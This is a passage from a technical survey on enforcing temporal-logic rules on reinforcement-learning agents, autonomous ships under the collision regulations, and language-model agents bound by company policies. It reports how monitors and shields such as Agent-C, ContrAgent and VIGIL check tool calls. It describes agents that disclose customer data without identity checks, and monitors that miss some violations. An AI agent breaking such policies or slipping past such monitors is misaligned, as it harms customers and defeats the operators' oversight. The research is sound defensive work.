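Hasanbeig and colleagues prove two theorems for finite MDPs. The first is that Q-learning will, in the limit, find a policy that satisfies the formula if one exists. This guarantee is weak, because they count a policy as satisfying the formula if it has any chance above zero of doing so. The second is that the policy with the highest expected return also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula, if the discount is "properly tuned".

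This condition matters because, with an ordinary discount, the robot might again risk a decoration to save two steps. Hasanbeig and colleagues suggest, as one option, discounting by a factor η only when the agent earns a reward. An endless series of rewards of 1 is then worth 1/(1 − η), however long the robot takes between them, so a safe detour doesn't reduce the total.

But η must also be close enough to 1. With η = 0.9, a policy that has a 50 per cent chance of serving coffee forever and otherwise earns nothing has an expected return of 5. A policy that always earns seven rewards and then breaks a decoration has a return of about 5.2, so it ranks higher even though it never satisfies the formula.

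How close to 1 is enough depends on the environment, which the designer doesn't know. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) points out that such methods match the true LTL objective only in a limit that no actual setting reaches. It also describes a 2014 translation by Sadigh and colleagues, for which other researchers later found counterexamples.

In tests, the formula helped most when rewards were rare. In a version of Pacman with more than 80,000 states, the agent found a stable winning policy after almost 80,000 games, while ordinary Q-learning with a reward for winning never found one. In a small grid where the agent had to keep visiting two areas and avoid a third, 50 iterations were enough, compared with 600 for the method by Sadigh and colleagues. The new automaton had three states instead of six, which halved the number of combined states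 to learn.

The agent also learned to fetch the key and open a door in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an earlier deep Q-learning agent had scored zero on average. The comparison is uneven because the earlier agent had only the screen image and the score, whereas Hasanbeig and colleagues extracted the objects' positions from the image, removed 12 of the 18 actions and modelled the movement of a rolling skull by hand.

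### Rewarding how well a rule is kept

An LTL formula is either true or false, so a robot that passes one centimetre from a vase does as well as one that passes a metre away. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds measured quantities and time limits. Manganaris and colleagues describe its robustness score, which is positive if a run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. The size of the score measures by how much.

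Suppose a robot must always stay at least 0.5 metres from every vase and must eventually, within the next minute, come within 0.2 metres of a desk. It passes the nearest vase at 0.8 metres, a margin of 0.3, and gets within 0.1 metres of the desk, a margin of 0.1. The score for an "always" rule is its worst margin over time, and the score for an "eventually" rule is its best. When "and" joins two rules, the combined score is the smaller of the two, so the robot scores 0.1. If it had passed the vase at 0.4 metres, it would have scored −0.1.

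When the score is used as a reward, the agent can learn whether it is improving even before it satisfies the rule. But the score can also change behaviour more than the designer wants. *Logic-VLA* (2026) trains a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, to obey STL formulas as well. One version maximized a smoothed robustness score directly. Doubling the weight of this score raised the share of runs that satisfied formulas seen in training from 76.2 to 78.8 per cent, but cut success at the actual task from 68.5 to 45.0 per cent.

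### What happens before the policy is optimal

All the theorems about these rewards concern the optimal policy, which a robot reaches, if at all, after many mistakes. In the grid experiments by Toro Icarte and colleagues, the agent took a random action one time in ten to explore. In a cell next to a decoration, one random move in four breaks it, so the robot has a 2.5 per cent chance of breaking it at each step there, even if it has learned the right route. Likewise, nothing stopped the ghosts from catching Pacman during those 80,000 training games.

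Changing the rewards to speed up learning can create further incentives for unwanted behavior. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested a standard technique that adds rewards for progress without changing which policy is optimal. In the coffee task, the robot then receives 0.9 for breaking a decoration before it has coffee and 1.0 afterwards. The optimal policy stays the same because the added rewards have a total discounted value of 0.9 whatever the robot does, even if it wanders forever. A successful delivery still earns more than breaking a decoration, but a robot that has never made a delivery has no experience of that difference.

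A rule that the robot can't fulfil causes a different problem. Hasanbeig and colleagues proved that their method then finds the policy that comes closest to fulfilling the rule, measured by how many sets of marked states it visits. If decorations block every route to the office, the robot still learns to fetch coffee. After that, it loses no reward by breaking the decorations, so it doesn't learn to avoid them.

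The rewards also depend on correct event detectors. If a detector misses the coffee, the reward machine stays in the wrong state and the robot gets no reward for the delivery. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume perfect detectors and acknowledge that this is unrealistic for many real problems.

### Rules that no fixed amount of training can guarantee

For most LTL formulas, no algorithm can guarantee the quality of the policy it learns, even if the designer accepts mistakes during training. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses a standard definition of such a guarantee, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and an error probability δ. In every environment, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is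 within ε of the best possible. The number of steps this takes may depend only on ε, δ, the formula and the size of the environment.

They proved that this is possible exactly for formulas whose truth can be determined within a fixed number of steps. These include "deliver coffee within 100 steps without breaking a decoration", but not "eventually deliver coffee" or "never break a decoration".

The proof uses two environments that look the same. In each, a robot stands in front of two jammed doors, and each push opens the chosen door with probability p. One door leads to the office and the other to a room with no exit, but the robot doesn't know which is which. The best policy is to keep pushing the office door, since the robot is then certain to reach the office. But until a door opens, the robot can only guess, and in one of the two environments its guess will be wrong at least half the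 time.

The chance that no door opens in N pushes is (1 − p)ᴺ. To keep the probability of a wrong policy at or below δ, the robot therefore needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

pushes. For δ = 0.05, that is 22 pushes if p is 0.1, about 2,300 if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since the robot doesn't know p, no number fixed in advance is enough. The same doors rule out a guarantee for "never enter the room with no exit". Yang, Littman and Carbin extend the argument to every other formula that no fixed number of steps can decide, by building a similar pair of environments for each.

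A deadline removes the difficulty. If the robot has only 100 steps and p is one in a million, even the best policy has about a one in 10,000 chance of reaching the office. Choosing the wrong door then makes almost no difference, so the robot doesn't need to learn which is right. Discounted rewards are similarly learnable because events in the distant future hardly count.

Yang, Littman and Carbin also ran several published LTL algorithms on environments of this kind, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The training needed for a nearly optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

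Under the theorem, a robot can still learn to avoid decorations, but a designer who knows nothing about the environment can't tell when it has practised enough. Knowing the smallest probability of any transition helps. If p is at least 0.01, the formula requires only 230 pushes. A designer can also set a deadline or accept an algorithm that reports a bound on how good its policy is, though that bound may be too wide to be useful.

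### Following instructions that were not part of the training

A robot trained only to deliver coffee can't fetch mail. In 2020, Toro Icarte and colleagues wrote that they did not know how to make a policy work with unfamiliar reward machines. Researchers have since trained single policies that take an LTL formula as part of their input and can attempt formulas that were not used in training.

In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) translate the formula into an automaton and extract a sequence of conditions from it. For the coffee robot, the sequence would be "coffee and no decoration", then "office and no decoration". One part of the network processes the logical structure of each condition. An attention mechanism lets the policy take later conditions into account, so the robot could choose a coffee machine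 on the way to the office.

According to an earlier version of the paper (2025), logical conditions allow a policy that has learned to achieve a and to achieve b to use what it has learned about "and" to achieve both at once. Previous methods, including *DeepLTL* (2024), treat each combination as a separate goal. Jackermeier and colleagues report better performance than earlier methods in several simulated environments.

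*One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) introduced GenZ-LTL, which works on the parts of a formula separately. The tests included formulas with long sequences and many prohibitions. One of these, taken from earlier work, was ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U (d ∧ (¬e U f)))), which means "avoid a until you reach b, then avoid c until you reach d, then avoid e until you reach f".

Such policies still have trouble with formulas that differ too much from those in training. *SpecRLBench* (2026) compares five methods, including DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL, and finds that performance drops when a new formula produces an unfamiliar automaton or a longer sequence of subgoals. GenZ-LTL is the only one of the five that models safety constraints explicitly, and its violation rate rose only slightly.

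The main version of *Logic-VLA* applies the idea to robots that work from camera images. Instead of maximizing the robustness score, it learns from pairs of runs, one that satisfies a formula and one that violates it. In three test settings, it satisfied the formulas 24.8 to 40.7 percentage points more often than the same model without access to the formulas, and task success fell by at most 1.8 points. The gains extended to formulas not in the training data.

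## Ships that must obey the collision regulations at sea

In the cases so far, engineers wrote the rules for one particular machine, but an autonomous ship has to follow the 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGS), which were meant for human crews. In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) translated the main rules for open water into temporal logic and built a pre-shield from them. Their agent learns to steer a container ship to a goal using only manoeuvres that comply with the translated rules.

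### What the regulations require

The regulations distinguish three kinds of encounter between two motor vessels on a collision course. The give-way vessel must get out of the way, and the stand-on vessel must hold its course and speed.

| Encounter | Give-way vessel | Required manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on | both ships | turn right |
| Crossing | the ship that has the other on its right | turn right |
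| Overtaking | the faster ship, coming from behind | turn to either side |

Rule 16, which also appears in the US *Code of Federal Regulations*, requires the give-way vessel to take "early and substantial action to keep well clear". Rule 8, as printed in the U.S. Coast Guard's *Amalgamated Navigation Rules*, requires action "made in ample time" and changes of course or speed that are "readily apparent" to the other ship, but both only "if the circumstances of the case admit".

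An officer on watch can interpret these phrases, but a program needs exact values in seconds, degrees and metres. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), which deals with road traffic, separates codification, which expresses the structure of a rule in logic, from concretisation, which gives its terms an exact meaning. Concretisation is harder to justify for ships because the regulations don't specify most of the numbers.

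### A crossing rule with its thresholds

Krasowski and Althoff use metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to LTL. With times in seconds, their rule for the give-way vessel in a crossing encounter is

G(crossing persists → (F[0, 130] turned right ∧ F[60, 200] ¬collision course)).

"F[0, 130]" means "at some moment in the next 130 seconds". The other terms have the following meanings.

- Collision course: at their present courses and speeds, the ships would come within two ship lengths of each other, and they are close enough to meet within 420 seconds.
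- Crossing: the ships are on a collision course, and the other ship is between 5 and 112.5 degrees to the right of the bow and heading left.
- Persists: the crossing would last at least 60 seconds if neither ship reacted.
- Turned right: the ship has changed its course by at least 20 degrees to the right.

If two ships approach the same point at right angles, both at 6 m/s, the rule begins to apply when each is about 2,520 metres from that point. The give-way vessel then has 130 seconds to turn and 200 seconds to end the collision course. "Early" therefore means at least 220 seconds before the ships would have met, and "substantial" means a turn of 20 degrees.

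Few of these numbers come from the regulations. The 112.5 degrees follow from Rule 13, which defines the sector behind a ship from which another ship counts as overtaking. The regulations give no width for the head-on sector. In *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules* (2021), Krasowski and Althoff write that other researchers usually set its limit at 5 or 10 degrees on either side of the bow. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025), Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, including Krasowski and Althoff, explain the 2024 thresholds only as a choice based on "domain knowledge".

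The choice of angle limit for a head-on encounter can reverse what a ship must do. Krasowski and Althoff (2024) set the limit at 5 degrees, and *Staying on Spec* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) set it at 10. Suppose a ship approaches a slower one at twice its speed, from 6 degrees to the left of the slower ship's bow and on a course 9 degrees off the exact opposite. With the 5-degree limit, this is a crossing and the slower ship must hold its course, but with the 10-degree limit, it is a head-on encounter and the slower ship must turn right.

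### Finding the manoeuvres that comply

The controller tracks which rule applies and is always in one of six states: no encounter, stand-on, head-on, crossing, overtaking or emergency. Krasowski and Althoff proved that two ships can never be in more than one kind of encounter at once, so the give-way and stand-on rules can't conflict. The emergency rule takes priority over all others.

When there is no encounter, the agent may combine any of seven accelerations with any of seven turning rates. A stand-on vessel may only hold its course and speed. For a give-way vessel, the program searches for compliant manoeuvres in three steps.

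1. It simulates each action that turns the ship at least 20 degrees in the required direction within 40 seconds.
2. It checks that the ships don't touch during the manoeuvre and are no longer on a collision course at the end. For this check, it assumes that the other ship holds its course and speed, and it enlarges that ship's outline as a safety margin.
3. If no manoeuvre passes, it extends them by another 40 seconds. The ship may turn further, or stop turning and hold or increase its speed. The search ends when a manoeuvre passes or after 200 seconds of simulated time.

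The agent chooses among the manoeuvres that passed and must follow its choice for at least 40 seconds. If the encounter has not ended by then, it may choose only among verified continuations.

Unlike the water tank's shield, this one may have no action it can permit. Krasowski and Althoff had to tune the thresholds by hand to keep the rules satisfiable. For example, the ship has to detect an encounter early enough to finish its manoeuvre before an emergency arises. They leave a proof that their thresholds achieve this to future work.

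### When the other ship does not give way

A stand-on vessel that always held its course would collide with any ship that failed to give way. The program therefore also uses reachability analysis to find every position the other ship could reach in the next 180 seconds. It assumes a top speed of 10 m/s and an acceleration of at most 0.045 m/s² in any direction, which can shift the ship up to 730 metres from where it would be at constant velocity. If these positions overlap with the agent's own path, an emergency controller takes over.

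This controller normally steers behind the other ship's stern. If the other ship is ahead and coming almost straight at it, steering for the stern would increase the danger, so the controller first turns 90 degrees. If the other ship is approaching from almost directly behind and speeding up would be enough, the controller accelerates. The emergency ends when the other ship is behind, moving away and more than 350 metres off.

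Krasowski and Althoff did not prove that these manoeuvres prevent collisions. The regulations don't define what minimising the risk means, so there was no specification to verify the manoeuvres against. For self-driving cars, engineers can plan an emergency manoeuvre that ends in a state that is safe indefinitely, but the regulations describe no such state for ships.

### Tests on synthetic and recorded encounters

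Dangerous encounters are rare in traffic records, so Krasowski and Althoff generated 2,000 of them, using 70 per cent for training and 30 per cent for testing. They also searched a month of ship-tracking data from three areas off the US coast and found 49 critical encounters. In each, the agent replaced one of the ships.

They trained three kinds of agent with PPO, ten of each. The first received a penalty for collisions. The second, representing the usual approach in this field, also received a reward for following the regulations. The third had the shield throughout training. The table also shows how the first two performed when the shield was added after training. A violation is either an encounter without the required manoeuvre or a ten-second step in which a stand-on vessel fails to hold its course.

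| Agent | Synthetic: goal reached | Synthetic: collisions | Synthetic: violations per run | Recorded: goal reached | Recorded: collisions | Recorded: violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty only | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | 83.1% | 0.41% | 0.75 |
| Reward for following the rules | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | 84.7% | 0.41% | 0.82 |
| Collision penalty, shield added later | 44.0% | 0% | 0 | 78.3% | 0% | 0 |
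| Rule reward, shield added later | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 82.4% | 0% | 0 |
| Shield in training and use | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 78.2% | 0% | 0 |

Rewarding agents for following the rules made little difference to compliance, and on recorded traffic the rewarded agents broke the rules slightly more often. The shield prevented every violation, but this mainly confirms that the program works, since the shield enforces the same formal rules used to count violations. The absence of collisions is better evidence for the shield, because the proof did not guarantee it.

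On synthetic encounters, the shield reduced performance only slightly when agents trained with it from the start. When it was added after training, agents reached the goal only about half as often as before, probably because it put them in situations they had rarely or never seen. On recorded traffic, the differences between the three shielded agents were not statistically significant. Those encounters were easier, and a collision rate of 0.41 per cent means two collisions in 490 runs.

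In the synthetic encounters, the other ship held an almost straight course at a nearly constant speed, so the only violation tested was failing to give way, never turning the wrong way. The emergency controller was active 6 per cent of the time with agents trained under the shield, and about 10 per cent of the time with agents given the shield after training.

### Training on encounters that expose mistakes

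Müller and colleagues looked for better training encounters instead of filtering actions. During training, an optimisation program searches for movements of the other ship that make the agent break a rule, and the agent then practises on them. The other ship must also obey the regulations, so that any violation is the agent's fault.

They trained agents with three such search programs and compared them with agents trained on random encounters. Each test set contained 10,000 encounters.

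| Measure | Random training | Training on mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Random encounters: goal reached | 75.1% | 44–47% |
| Random encounters: a rule applied | 21.0% | 33–38% |
| Random encounters: complied, all runs | 95.7% | 96–97% |
| Random encounters: complied when a rule applied | 78.3% | 89–90% |
| Difficult encounters: complied when a rule applied | 35.9% | 72–73% |

In the runs where a rule applied, one kind of agent was clearly more compliant than the other. Over all runs, the two seem almost equally compliant, because no rule applied in most runs and a formula of the form "if there is an encounter, then turn" is also true when there is no encounter. Even the more compliant agents broke the rules more than a quarter of the time on the difficult encounters, and their compliance made them reach the goal much less often on the random ones. Müller and colleagues suggest adding a safeguard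 like the 2024 shield when compliance has to be guaranteed.

### Correcting an action in road traffic and elsewhere

Krasowski and Althoff's method of predicting the other ship's positions comes from research on road traffic. A shield can also use reachable sets to correct an action instead of ruling it out. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022) calculates the states a system could reach for all possible actions at once. If the agent's action could lead to an unsafe state, the shield replaces it with the closest safe action.

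In the dL example, when the train is moving at 20 m/s with 230 metres of clear track, the monitor rejects an acceleration of 1 m/s² and the train brakes. Projection would instead reduce the acceleration to about 0.48 m/s², the highest value that still lets the train stop in time. Projection suits controls such as a car's accelerator or steering wheel, which can take any value within a range. The ship's shield requires a finite list of actions because it checks them one by one, and Krasowski and Althoff suggest projection as a way to remove this limit.

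The closest safe action is often only just safe, which leaves little room for errors in the model. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a 2019 argument that moving as far as possible from danger works better in uncertain real environments. At sea, the smallest correction may also conflict with the regulations, which call for a give-way vessel to make a substantial turn. A give-way vessel whose policy favours going straight would always make the smallest turn the formula allows.

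### What the formal rules leave out

The formal crossing rule differs from the regulations in two ways. Rule 8 allows a ship to avoid a collision by changing its speed, and requires it to slow down or stop if necessary. A ship that slows down to let the other pass but does not turn violates the formula. Under Rule 8, ships should also avoid a succession of small alterations, but several small turns that add up to 20 degrees within 130 seconds satisfy the formula. The controller avoids this second problem because it requires the whole turn within 40 seconds.

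Krasowski and Althoff also assume that the ship has exact data on the other vessel's position, course and speed, whereas Rule 7 warns against relying on "scanty radar information". The proof covers only two motor vessels on the open sea, without fixed obstacles or traffic lanes. A ship moving faster than 10 m/s (about 19 knots) could leave the area the emergency prediction covers.

Even with exact measurements, predicting a single path for the other ship can be dangerous. Dietrich and colleagues tested this with a model tugboat and a model drillship in a wave tank. The tugboat used conventional steering, not a learned policy, and turned away when a monitor detected a head-on or crossing encounter. One monitor predicted a single path for the drillship. Another calculated the set of positions the drillship would probably stay within, and reacted as soon as any of them would create an encounter.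 A third used the estimated time until the ships were closest, a common measure in shipping.

Each monitor faced 40 encounters, half of them in waves. The tugboat had five collisions when using the single-path monitor, one when using the time-based monitor and none when using the set-based monitor. Three of the five collisions happened in head-on encounters in waves. A motion-capture system supplied the positions of both model ships, so the experiment tested how the monitors handled uncertainty about the drillship's movements, but not how they handled poor radar data.

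When three ships meet, the rules can conflict. A ship may have to hold its course because another is overtaking it, and at the same time turn right for a third that is crossing from the right. The regulations for two ships don't settle which duty comes first. Krasowski and Althoff therefore say that regulators need to extend them before anyone can verify compliance in such traffic. Müller and colleagues add that it would be difficult even to show that an extended set of rules can always be satisfied.

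Human crews already face such conflicts, and Rule 2 leaves room for their judgement. It allows a ship to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger, and holds the crew responsible for neglecting any precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen". The emergency controller covers part of the provision on immediate danger, but none of the formulas covers the required precautions, so a ship could satisfy every formula and still be at fault.

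## Language-model agents that must follow a company's rules

Company manuals, like the collision regulations, are written for people. A retailer's manual may require staff to identify a customer before discussing an order. Some companies now give such manuals to language-model agents, which are language models that read the manual and the conversation and act by calling software tools, for example to look up an order or issue a refund.

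The language model is the learned policy, and each tool call is an action. Nobody has a full model of the environment, which would have to predict what customers write and what every database returns. Most programs that enforce rules on these agents therefore use the history of calls to allow or block the next one. Unlike the tank's shield, they don't plan ahead. Planning ahead matters less here than for a train, which must start braking early, because an agent can avoid a forbidden refund right up to the moment of the call. It becomes more important when a rule requires something to happen later, such as a confirmation after every refund.

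### The rule about identifying the customer

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, introduced Agent-C, a program that enforces such rules. One of their examples is a retailer's policy from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Under that policy, the agent "should always first confirm the user ID by email or name+zip".

In one task, a customer wants to return a camera and gives an order number. Kamath and colleagues ran this task with DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether another model is following a written policy. The agent looked up the order and disclosed its details without first identifying the customer, and DynaGuard allowed this.

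The formal version of the rule covers every order o and every time t:

show(o) at t → at some earlier time, identify succeeded and returned the owner of o.

The customer must therefore be the owner of that order. Ordinary LTL has no variables for orders or customers, so a designer would need a separate formula for each order. Agent-C's rule language has such variables. It can also query the shop's database for facts that the history of calls may not contain, such as who owns an order.

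The shop's rule in Agent-C resembles the robot's rule about the key, (¬open) U key, but it requires identification only if the agent shows an order. If it used "until", identification would have to happen eventually, and a customer who only asked about opening hours would break the rule by never giving an email address.

### Checking a call before the tool runs

When the language model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the history and passes the updated history and the rules to Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. Agent-C allows the call if at least one continuation of the session would satisfy every rule.

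Agent-C's test is weaker than the one for the water tank, which requires a safe continuation to exist whatever the environment does. Suppose a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens. Agent-C lets the agent open a file because a closing call could follow, but it can't ensure that one does. If the agent tries to finish with the file still open, the session ends with an error.

Agent-C's response to a failed check depends on its access to the language model. If the model's weights are public, Agent-C can delete the rejected call's tokens (the small pieces of text the model generates), make the same choice less likely and let the model continue from that point. Commercial providers don't give access to all the token probabilities, so with their models Agent-C discards the whole call and prompts the model again. After a set number of failures, it gives the model an error message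 instead of running a tool.

In the camera example, Agent-C rejects the order lookup and the agent identifies the customer first. Deleting only the rejected tokens works better than starting again. With Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights, the agent completed 42.1 per cent of the retail tasks with deletion and 36.5 per cent with restarts, which also used more tokens.

Kamath and colleagues proved that if the history obeys the rules, it will still obey them after any call that Agent-C permits. They also proved that every session that ends without an error obeys the rules. The proofs assume that no other program changes the database in the meantime, which may not hold in a busy shop.

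### Retail and airline tests

The tests used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, with another language model playing the customer. The policy was in the agent's instructions whether or not Agent-C was running. The table shows averages over three trials.

| Tasks | Model | Obeyed the rules: alone | Obeyed the rules: Agent-C | Task success: alone | Task success: Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
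| Retail | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Retail | GPT-5 | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Airline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Kamath and colleagues also wrote 34 tasks in which the customer wants something the rules forbid. Across all 199 tasks, Agent-C raised conformance from 77.4 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5. The added tasks considerably lower the figures without Agent-C. On the 17 added retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone obeyed the rules only 24 per cent of the time.

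The rise in task success is partly due to how success was defined. A task counted as a failure if the agent broke a rule, even if it reached the right result.

Smaller models gained more. Qwen3-32B completed 25.5 per cent of the ordinary retail tasks alone, 53.3 per cent with Agent-C and 9.6 per cent with DynaGuard. AgentSpec, an earlier system with handwritten rules, reached 37.4 per cent on these tasks and did slightly better than Agent-C on the airline tasks. Agent-C was also slower, averaging 480 seconds per ordinary task, compared with 333 without any safeguard.

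Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both date from 2025, and stronger models have appeared since. The later studies in this section mostly used models of the same generation or small newer ones, so they don't show how often the strongest models of late 2026 would break these rules unaided.

### What 100 per cent conformance leaves out

As with the ships, the score measures how well the agent follows the rules as someone encoded them, so missing or wrong rules don't lower it.

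The retailer's refund policy, for example, requires a refund to go to the original payment method or to "an existing gift card". The formula that Kamath and colleagues print accepts the original method or any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", but it doesn't check that the customer already has the card. The refund tool or another rule might check this, but the formula alone would allow a refund that violates the policy.

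Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail rules from the policy document. With these rules, Qwen3-8B reached 100 per cent conformance and 42.1 per cent task success, the same as with handwritten rules. The conformance figure is weak evidence that Claude translated the policy correctly, since Agent-C enforces whatever rules it receives. The unchanged task success is more informative because rules that were much too strict would probably have lowered it, although rules that were too lax might not have.

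In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) present ContrAgent, a system that expresses each rule as a contract. Each contract pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee that the agent must meet if the assumption holds. The contracts detected 75.1 per cent of 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had completed a forbidden action. Perfect information about whether the action had succeeded would have raised this only to 75.4 per cent. They attribute the remaining misses to requirements that the contracts didn't cover.

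ContrAgent did better in live tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash in seven customer-service domains.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no written procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Written procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model as a judge | 24% | 98% |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% |

The comparison with the first row overstates the benefit of the contracts, because the agent in that row had never received the procedure. The agent with contracts was only slightly safer than one that had received the procedure, but it completed many more permitted tasks. The live result is also hard to reconcile with the recorded runs, where the contracts caught only 55 per cent of this model's violations.

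A conformance score also depends on which rules it includes, and it is a poor measure of harm if it counts a breach of etiquette the same as a wrongful refund. Xiao and colleagues checked recorded customer-service runs by Claude 3.7, an older model. Across three domains, it completed 25 to 60 per cent of the tasks in all four attempts, but it broke a rule in at least one attempt at each of these tasks. Almost all its successful runs broke the same rule, a ban on writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Excluding that rule from the score, the model completed 59, 26 and 19 per cent of the tasks in the three domains in all four attempts without a violation.

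### How many company rules a program can enforce

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 sets of tests for the safety and security of language-model agents. Of these, 61 per cent stated no rules for the agent to follow, and 24 per cent gave only broad goals such as refusing "anything unsafe". Only seven contained rules precise enough to check.

Hong and colleagues then went through three policies sentence by sentence, leaving out sentences that weren't requirements for the agent.

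| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by a program |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 51 | 42 |
| In-car voice assistant | 18 | 17 |
| Medical records assistant | 57 | 34 |

The overall share is 74 per cent, but it depends heavily on the medical policy, which language models wrote for the study because the original tests had none. A hospital's own policy might give a different result.

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 needed only simple measures, usually a check inside the tool. For example, the tool that cancels a ticket can compare the customer's identity with the name on the ticket. The other five, all in the medical policy, needed temporal logic or tracking of where information flows. This is an argument against using a system like Agent-C for every requirement. Hong and colleagues were surprised that the airline tests let an agent cancel a flight that had already taken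 place. A few lines of code in the tool would prevent this.

The remaining requirements concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, or common sense. One prohibits the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A program could block compensation until the customer types the exact word "compensation", but this would be a cruder rule than the airline's.

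Hong and colleagues also measured how often agents broke the enforceable rules when the rules appeared only in the prompt. Switching on the checks made violations of these rules impossible by construction.

| Tasks and model | Runs with a violation, no checks | Task success, no checks | Task success, checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
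| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Unlike the Agent-C tests, these used each test's original scoring for task success, so the gains don't come from a definition of success that penalizes every violation. Both airline gains could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that the checks help because a blocked call returns an error message explaining what was wrong, so the agent can try something else.

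### Planning the rest of the task

An agent that learns only what it may not do can get stuck repeating the same blocked call. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a shield that plans ahead. One of its examples is a manual for booking business trips. The agent must check the distance before booking, must not book a flight for a trip of less than 500 kilometres, and must eventually make the booking.

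MENTOR turns the manual into LTL formulas and computes a game between the agent and its environment, as in the water tank example. The game stays small because the environment's only moves are the tool results the rules depend on, such as "under 500 kilometres" or "booking confirmed". In each state, MENTOR marks the calls that would make a violation unavoidable and those that bring the task closer to completion. If the agent tries to book too early, MENTOR blocks the call and suggests checking the distance. If the agent tries to finish without a booking, MENTOR reminds it that one is still needed. A solver separately checks details such as the ticket class.

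Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR on three benchmarks covering eight domains, and counted a task as completed only if the agent did it correctly in all five attempts. They ran two commercial models on four of the domains. The share of completed tasks rose from 21–62 per cent, depending on the domain, to 40–77 per cent with GPT-5.4 mini, and from 23–64 per cent to 26–72 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models are small, and they clearly found the manuals hard.

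MENTOR needs a second language model to turn written tool results into the symbols used in the rules, so grounding can fail here too. MENTOR checks only tool calls, so an agent could follow every rule about bookings and still give the traveller false information in its reply. For this reason, Anand and colleagues don't consider MENTOR suitable for tasks that involve conversation with people.

### Rules for packaged skills

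Agents increasingly use "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that software companies publish. In *VIGIL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that checks whether agents use skills as their written specifications require. In one example, an agent processing video for a self-driving car must validate its estimate of the camera's motion before using it to pick out moving objects. The agent skips the validation, but each call looks correct by itself, so the mistake is visible only in the history of calls.

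On 152 recorded runs, VIGIL detected 69 of the 72 that broke a rule and raised false alarms on 8 of the other 80. A language model that judged the full history detected 48 of the 72 and raised 5 false alarms. VIGIL's misses included steps inside a script, which don't reach the monitor as separate calls. One false alarm came from a mistranslated rule. The specification restricted bulk calendar changes, but the language model that wrote the formula left out "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment.

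Li and colleagues also ran VIGIL on 216 uses of published skills and confirmed violations in 34. Some of the faults were in the specifications, so even a perfect translation into logic would have preserved them. One of NVIDIA's workflows set no limit on how often an agent could resubmit a failed job, which could run up large computing bills. An example in a Cloudflare skill contradicted the skill's own rule about handling secrets.

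### Who writes the formulas

Experts also make mistakes when they write formulas by hand. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* after a talk on robot planning whose introduction to LTL contained an error that nobody in the audience pointed out. Over two years, they surveyed three classes of students and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. Both groups made similar errors, most often when translating English into LTL. Errors in this direction are also the most dangerous, because a tool will enforce the wrong formula without warning.

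A bank's rule shows how easily this happens: "If a customer ever reports fraud, the account must always be locked." A word-for-word translation is

F fraud → G locked.

But G applies from the start of the run, so this formula requires the account to be locked even before the customer reports anything. The bank probably means

G(fraud → G locked),

which locks the account from the report onwards. Even this version never allows anyone to unlock the account, which the bank may not have intended either.

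Language models could do the translation instead. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, translate each of 15 requirements from real software documents five times. They conclude that general-purpose models are becoming useful assistants for this work. That would be a large advance on an earlier study they cite, in which a specially trained model correctly translated 46.4 per cent of requirements into a related logic, and a general model given a few examples correctly translated 2 per cent.

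One of their measures, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k translations is correct. With n translations, of which c are correct, the formula is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

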